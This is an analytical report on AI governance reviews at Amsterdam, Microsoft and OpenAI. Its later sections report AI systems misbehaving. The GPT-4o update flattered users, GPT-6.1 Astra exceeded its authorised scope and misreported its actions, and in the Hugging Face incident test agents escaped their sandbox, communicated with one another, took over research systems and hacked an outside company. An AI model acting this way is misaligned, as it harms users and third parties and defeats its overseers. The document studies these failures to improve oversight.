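The pilot supports her on the risk of bias, but it could not settle the council's other objections. Even if Smart Check had worked perfectly, the city would still have been profiling every applicant to find a small number of frauds, and a resident could have thought this an unjustified intrusion. An official could reply that the model was meant to find honest mistakes as well as fraud, and that sparing people debt is worth some loss of privacy. Testing for bias cannot resolve this disagreement about values.

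The elected council was the natural place for that argument, but its members heard about the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. She later worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all. She also recalled discussing with a colleague other ways the city could have spent the money, such as on more staff for personal contact with residents. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

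The second reading is therefore more convincing about the decision to begin, and the first about the decision to stop. The recipients' representatives influenced only how the model would work, though openresearch.amsterdam calls their part in its development "crucial". A veto would have given 15 unelected people a great deal of power over city policy. A more modest reform would be to consult them before development starts and have the elected council vote on any objection to the project's purpose. Officials could also be required to answer such objections in writing, as they already must when they depart from the Personal Data Commission's advice.

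In January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink's announcement, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Until a replacement was ready, the city planned to consult on important decisions with organisations that represent welfare recipients, though no regulation would require it to.

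## Microsoft: a bypassed safety board and a customer whose use changed

Microsoft's reviewers often have to judge products that customers can use for almost anything, whereas Amsterdam's reviewers knew that Smart Check would do one job in one city office. Microsoft has reviewed its riskiest AI projects since 2019. But in 2022 it reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without clearance from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. In 2025, journalists revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

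### Reviews of sensitive uses

A Microsoft team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI if its project is a "sensitive use", according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives three triggers. A project needs review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
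- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might

Because the triggers include misuse, a team should find it harder to avoid review by writing that people will make every decision.

The office advises product and sales teams on these projects. A council of senior executives, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the whole responsible AI programme. Microsoft describes the office's role as guidance and oversight, which leaves it unclear who makes the final decision when a product team disagrees with it.

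The office has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including about 450 in the year to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft breaks the cases down by subject but does not say how many it approved, restricted or refused.

Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year, or about 48 a week. Employees answer a few factual questions about a project, and software then selects the requirements the project must meet. Like Meta's questionnaire, this process depends on the employees' answers, though Microsoft says it has added quality checks.

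One of the sensitive-use cases was Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The reviewers worried that it might obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Someone who tells it to "deal with my inbox" may therefore have permitted more than they realise. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

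Another case was Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's medical records. More than 250 clinicians, along with members of the public, helped evaluate it, and Microsoft at first released it only to selected American adults. In both cases, review appears to have caught potential harms, since the products launched with restrictions that addressed specific dangers. But Microsoft chose the examples and does not separate what the reviewers demanded from what the product teams would have done anyway.

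Outright refusals are harder to assess. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications. Without knowing which ones, outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up valuable business or applications with little demand.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a Deployment Safety Board for the most capable models. Microsoft wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or later deployment. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model reviewed this way.

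In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that GPT-4 had reached the public before the safety board cleared it. According to Madhyamam's summary of their account, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested the model through its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without users' knowledge. It did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had sat on its board of directors, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

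Older reports support part of this. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) noted that users in India had apparently used the chatbot months before its problems became widely known. Futurism found that some testers were complaining on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum by late November 2022. After that story ran, a Microsoft spokesperson seemed to confirm that the company had tested the chatbot earlier than people had thought. These reports are better evidence of an early test than of which model the testers were using or what the board knew.

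Microsoft officially launched the new Bing in February 2023, and its *RAI for the new Bing* (2023) confirms that the product ran partly on GPT-4. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Smith wrote that Microsoft's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms. Later that year, the company cited its joint board's review of GPT-4. Both statements could be true even if the New Yorker's account is right, because the board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test and before the wider launch. Neither statement identifies who authorised the test.

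The known harm is modest. Testers complained of problems similar to those seen after the launch, when the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine. None of these accounts documents an injury or a financial loss. But people took part in a test without being told, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Microsoft could also have used the complaints as a warning, yet the chatbot still behaved strangely in public more than two months later.

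If the reported sequence is right, the board made no decision about the Indian test. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, approved a faulty model, and investigators could later read their emails and see which faults they had accepted. A bypass leaves no such record. It also doesn't change the board's statistics. If the board had reviewed ten models and refused two, its refusal rate would be 20% whether Microsoft had bypassed it once or five times.

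A technical lock would be a better safeguard than cleverer reviewers or longer meetings, neither of which would have helped. With the lock, Microsoft's servers would not offer a new model to outside users until someone had entered the board's approval. Microsoft could also compare its list of live experiments with the board's decisions every week and investigate any experiment without a matching decision.

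The wording of the trigger also matters, because an engineer could argue that mixing a model into some search results in one country is an experiment, not a "release" or a "deployment". The federal rules for AI let agencies exempt small pilots, but only if a named official certifies them. Microsoft could simply require a decision before anyone outside the two companies receives a model's output. Microsoft's later *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that its reviews included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers rent OpenAI's models. A trial inside Bing adds nothing to that service, so the statement doesn't quite settle whether such a trial would be reviewed.

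### Intercepted calls on Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and ready-made AI services such as translation. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was using Azure to store millions of Palestinians' phone calls. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

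The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions. Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

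Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the archive. Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All of these people were anonymous, and the leaked documents are stronger evidence that the recordings were stored than of how the army used them.

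Accounts of what Microsoft knew differ sharply. The head of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then worked together daily on a separate area of Azure for the unit. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was, but that it was "pretty clear" once they heard the unit had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services.

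### Two reviews of the same customer

Three months before the investigation appeared, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

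This warning did not cover the most important gap, which is that Microsoft does not open customers' files in such investigations, even though the archive the journalists described was on its servers. A search that leaves out both the customer's own machines and the contents of its cloud storage will often find no evidence of misuse even when it exists.

According to the same announcement, the Israeli government asked Microsoft for emergency help in rescuing hostages, beyond what its contracts covered, in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Microsoft approved some requests and denied others, and says it considered the privacy of civilians in Gaza. It has not described the requests it refused. Microsoft was evidently able to examine a sensitive customer's special requests one at a time, but ordinary use of a subscription involves no such request.

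After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. An Associated Press report in The Financial Express, *Microsoft cuts Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), described the finding more strongly, as a determination that Microsoft's products had helped carry out mass surveillance.

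The second review used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Like the first, it did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft presumably had many of these records in May, including the bills for storage in the Netherlands, so privacy does not fully explain why the first review missed them. The likelier explanation is that the second team knew what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

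After the story came out, the Israeli military told +972 Magazine in a statement that it had never worked with Microsoft to store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings.

### After the withdrawal

Microsoft's disabling of the services may not have ended the surveillance or done much for the people recorded. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites Guardian reports that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the country soon after the story and had planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

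In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company checks for human-rights risks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). In May 2026 EFF, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. The head of Microsoft Israel left the same month. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about how the defence ministry used its systems.

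Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged and does not mention the departure. In it, Microsoft promises to review national-security work more closely before signing a contract, and to conduct further reviews when a project's scope changes or an event such as a war occurs. Employees also get clearer guidance and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Another change concerns security clearances, which could be important because an employee with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell colleagues abroad.

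The Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleged in a complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft's processing of the calls had facilitated war crimes, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate a different use. They allege that servers in the Netherlands support an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work or seek medical care, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The groups rely on records from a Microsoft whistleblower, so if they are right, an insider has again exposed a use that the company's public statements had not disclosed.

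### Why approving a customer says little about later uses

A reviewer can at least ask how a hiring tool ranks applicants, but learns little from knowing that a cloud service stores files, because it does this for film studios and intelligence agencies alike. The same translation service can turn a hospital leaflet into Arabic or an intercepted call into Hebrew. Testing it beforehand would show how accurately it translates, but not whose words it will be translating in three years.

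Approving a customer isn't enough, because one customer may use Microsoft's products for many purposes. Israel's defence ministry bought office software, protection against cyberattacks and cloud storage from Microsoft. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the first two and objected to using the storage for an archive of a population's phone calls. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but someone still has to notice when a customer violates them.

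Use-case drift can also be hard to distinguish from a use that the customer concealed or never described. Microsoft says the work began as cybersecurity, in which case the unit's use changed a great deal after approval. But according to the intelligence sources, Sariel wanted mass storage of calls from the beginning, which would mean the original description was incomplete. There was probably some drift in either case, since an intelligence officer said the army became more eager to store surveillance data from Gaza after the war began, when it expected to control the territory for a long time.

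A new review would catch a change in the customer's use, but a more thorough first review is better protection against an incomplete description of that use. By 2022, lawyers in Israel's justice ministry had warned in an opinion that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft could have considered the same risk as the supplier.

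### What closer monitoring would cost

Microsoft could detect more misuse by reading customers' files, but most of the people whose privacy it invaded would have done nothing wrong. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 large customers, ten of which run prohibited surveillance. It flags accounts that combine very large audio archives with heavy use of transcription. If it flags eight of the ten and 1% of the rest, about 100 of the 108 flagged accounts will belong to innocent customers.

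Those 100 might include broadcasters, call centres and hospitals. Opening their files would expose patients and callers who never chose to deal with the provider. In Unit 8200's case, Microsoft's investigators would have had to listen to Palestinians' private calls, intruding on their privacy a second time. Customers with secrets to protect might also move to a provider that inspects less, or encrypt their files so that nobody else could read them.

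Microsoft had less intrusive options. It knew how much data the ministry stored, where it was stored, and which AI services the ministry bought. Its engineers had also helped to build the unit's separate area. According to internal documents from 2023, the unit hoped to increase its data on Microsoft's servers tenfold. If Microsoft had required a new review each time a military customer's storage doubled, a tenfold increase would have triggered three reviews. The start of the war would have been another obvious reason for a review.

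At each review, Microsoft could have asked the ministry to state in writing what the data was, whom it concerned and what the AI services did with it. The ministry might have refused to answer, or it might have lied, as GAO's invented gel company did to the review boards. But Microsoft could have declined to expand the service until the ministry answered. Without opening any recordings, it could also have checked the answer against what its own engineers knew.

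## OpenAI's launch decisions on GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft ran with OpenAI reportedly never made a decision on the test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI also has its own launch reviews. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt something was off, and it withdrew the update within days. In September 2026 it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions.

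### Who can stop a launch

| Group | Part in a launch | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Research and safety staff | Test the model and its safeguards | Report the results |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Judges whether the safeguards are sufficient | Recommends approval, more tests or stronger protections |
| Senior management | Decides | Can reject the group's recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Oversees management's decisions | Can delay or halt a release |

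The advisory group's role comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

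OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that management makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group is therefore an adviser, like the Zurich ethics committee, and only the board committee can overrule management.

Since at least September 2024, the committee has had authority under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members in September 2024 were a technology executive, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. OpenAI restructured as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, but the committee stayed with the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made the committee's oversight a condition of allowing the restructuring.

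Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, finds this testimony encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models were involved or why. Even so, the two delays are better evidence that the committee has real power than a written mandate would be.

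The campaign has several worries about the committee. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director within a year of the restructuring. The two directors it had added by then, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

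OpenAI also reorganised the staff who supply the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper and the company agree about the new arrangement but differ over what to call it. Separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, and all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, whose predecessor left in July.

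TNW reasonably argues that, under this arrangement, specialists who work beside the engineers may have more influence than a central team whose reports nobody acts on. The danger is that each specialist sees only part of a model. Suppose a model is very good at breaking into computers and also tends to ignore its instructions. The cybersecurity leader might accept the first because customers want it, and someone else might accept the second because it rarely causes trouble in office work. Jain would have to notice that the combination is dangerous.

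The framework was out of date by then. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had classed a model as Critical without first writing those safeguards into the framework, and that it was improvising them.

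OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to comply with Californian and European law. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework weaker, partly because it mostly covers models that outsiders use and omits the commitment to stop development at Critical. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but apparently not for breaking a promise that appears only in the older one.

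### The GPT-4o update

The fullest account of the failed update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them too much. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, within a week of withdrawing the update, but it admitted that people inside the company had noticed something wrong.

To train a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward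 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The reviewers then had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
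| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process | None |

OpenAI chose to rely on favourable measurements over what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and began the launch on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

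The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health, but did not say how many people it affected. Monitoring and user feedback exposed the fault in three days, much faster than anyone noticed the errors in Messenger Kids. But the feedback came from ordinary users who had not agreed to test the model.

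### Why the numbers won

OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up from users, and the user trial measured much the same thing, so it could not have settled the question. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could do well in both training and the trial.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such a trial can add. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault such as sycophancy, and users like 80% of updates, whether faulty or sound. A favourable trial then leaves the chance of a fault at 10%, however many users take part. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. Their unease would raise the chance of a fault to 31% (0.06 ÷ 0.195), so their vague remark would be more informative than the trial.

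OpenAI could not sensibly cancel every update that made a tester uneasy, because in the example testers would doubt roughly 20 of every 100 updates, and 14 of those 20 would be sound. A better response would have been to ask the testers which replies had bothered them and then look for the same fault in more conversations. If the old version agreed too readily in 5% of replies and the new one in 10%, checking about 430 replies from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI already runs large sets of automatic tests, so this would be a small job.

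The warning was vague partly because nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But the launch review did not yet include any of this work or test for sycophancy. Meta's failure was different, because its chatbot reviewers had approved a bad rule.

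The higher levels of review probably didn't help either. Flattery that harms some users a little at a time does not meet the definition of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised only ten days before it finished rolling out the update. The board committee receives briefings on major releases, but OpenAI considered this update too subtle to announce in advance. The company does not name the people who made the decision.

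OpenAI promised several changes afterwards:

| Promise | Would it have helped in April 2025? |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Yes, directly |
| Let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality block a launch, even without precise measurements | Yes, if managers had taken the testers' unease seriously |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Yes, on the same condition |
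| Let volunteers try some models before launch | Perhaps, though volunteers may enjoy flattery too |
| Improve offline tests and user trials | Only if they had covered sycophancy |
| Check more carefully that models follow the Model Spec | Probably, since it discourages sycophancy |
| Announce small updates and explain known limitations | No, but users might have reported the fault sooner |

The second promise was the most important. Until then, OpenAI had used tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches. Under the new rule, a model could fail review for deceiving users even if it would not help terrorists or hackers.

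### A model that did not check back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal story earlier that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

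Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its actions properly. Ray adds that the model was willing to go beyond its task without asking for further directions.

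Each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a programmer asks the model to repair one test, and it also rewrites part of the payment system. The programmer can undo the change if the model reports it, but if the model mentions only the test, the change may stay until customers' payments fail.

Staying within limits can also conflict with being persistent. A model that works for hours without help has to keep going when it meets an obstacle. If it lacks permission to open a customer database, a cautious model will stop and ask, and its user may come back in the evening to find nothing done. A persistent model may look for another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore reward breaking limits, unless something else in the training penalises it. Such training may have given GPT-6.1 Astra both the ability to work for hours without help, which was meant to sell it, and one of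 the faults that stopped it.

Unlike the GPT-4o reviewers, OpenAI's staff now had tests for the behaviour that worried them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model released on 3 September, covers whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for instance about code or when a search tool is broken. Another test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

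If GPT-6.1 Astra took this test, a single violation would have made it look worse than a predecessor that scored zero, but a difference that small could be chance. If GPT-6 Astra had broken no limits in 100 attempts, its true violation rate could still have been nearly 4%, so two or three violations by its successor would have shown little. But Jain described high levels of deception, which suggests the problem was larger than that.

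OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1. Customers who had expected a new model in October waited two to seven weeks longer. On a test of professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

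OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two tracked categories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had been the company's first Critical model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains, and OpenAI released that one too, with stronger protections. A dangerous ability alone therefore did not stop a launch. By Jain's account, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved. Bad behaviour can do more damage when a model is able to break into well-protected systems.

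### The November 2026 requirements

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch. A summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by employees, and use by customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may pause training or withhold the model.

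Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. In others, OpenAI replays records of past work in Codex to see how the new model would have acted. OpenAI also measures how easily its monitors could detect misbehaviour. For example, a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not.

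OpenAI requires more alignment and safety tests before it releases a model to customers. For its most advanced models, it also runs automated attacks and publishes its evaluation results. Outside testers examine the most capable ones, and staff review the monitoring alerts raised while employees were using the model.

Replaying past work clearly improves on the GPT-4o trial because reviewers can judge what the model did instead of whether someone liked it. But programming records are poorly suited to detecting flattery, so reviewers would also need to replay conversations in which people ask for personal advice.

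The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞, so someone must first decide which ones it sees. The board committee oversees them. A model may behave differently in a test than at work, particularly if it recognises the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this problem and combines fixed tests with monitoring and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

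OpenAI also wants to move part of the review earlier. On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing the later, reward-based part of its training. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation.

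### Why OpenAI stopped the second model

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o. In 2025 its testers had only a feeling to weigh against several good results. In 2026 Jain could point to two named faults and a comparison with an earlier model. A manager who wanted to launch anyway would have had to explain why a more deceptive product was acceptable. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to let deception block a launch, and it kept that promise in 2026.

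The standard may still have been loose, because "worse than its predecessor" depends on the predecessor. If OpenAI had compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that exceeded its authorised target 40% of the time would have counted as an improvement. A fixed limit set before the tests would prevent this.

Public pressure is another plausible explanation. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. In August the company slowed its training, and Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*. Siddiqui (2026) recounts in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by mid-September former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, employees had resigned, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed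 a joint safety pause with rival companies. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend if it had then caused a similar incident.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the July incident was still fresh, and pressure alone does not explain that decision. Pressure and testing probably worked together. OpenAI based its test of authorised targets on the July incident, which also gave managers a stronger reason to act on a bad result. At JPMorgan, the pressure had been in the opposite direction.

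OpenAI also lost fairly little by withholding the model. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which may have made it less eager to attract more use. But OpenAI would have lost little by withholding the GPT-4o update as well, because users already had the previous version and OpenAI expected them to hardly notice the new one. Having another model available may have made the 2026 decision easier, but it can't explain why OpenAI decided differently in 2025.

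Defined tests therefore seem to be the most important difference between the two cases, with pressure as a strong second influence. The evidence for the GPT-6.1 Astra case comes mostly from what OpenAI told journalists, and two cases are few to judge from. The scores of all three Astra models on the two tests Jain mentioned would help to check this judgement. OpenAI probably held GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to the same standard if GPT-6.2 did clearly better, but probably lowered the standard once it needed a new product if they scored about the same.

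## Internal use and outside checks at frontier developers

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Developers have models attempt tasks on real computers as part of training, test them for dangerous abilities, and let staff use them for everyday work. A check at public release comes after much of this activity and does not cover models the developer never intends to release.

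Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. A customer's AI agent might have access to one company's files, but an agent that writes code for Anthropic could have access to the systems that train and monitor the next model.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing a single model at release. It had tried this in a pilot on internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

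### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. The agents had left the isolated environment where they were supposed to work, reached the internet and shared discoveries with one another. They also took control of some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to one research model and says the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data.

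That model was a prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so it had never come up for a launch decision. The approvals that OpenAI describes were smaller ones, in which staff on duty let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert in this table, and the rest comes from OpenAI:

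| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity put a shared internal service out of action | The security team repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed |
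| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

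Before 19 July, staff decided whether to continue a test or repair a service, but nobody seems to have reconsidered whether the model was safe to run. A simple rule sending a model back to reviewers after any unauthorised internet access could have forced that decision. The first such review would have taken place in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

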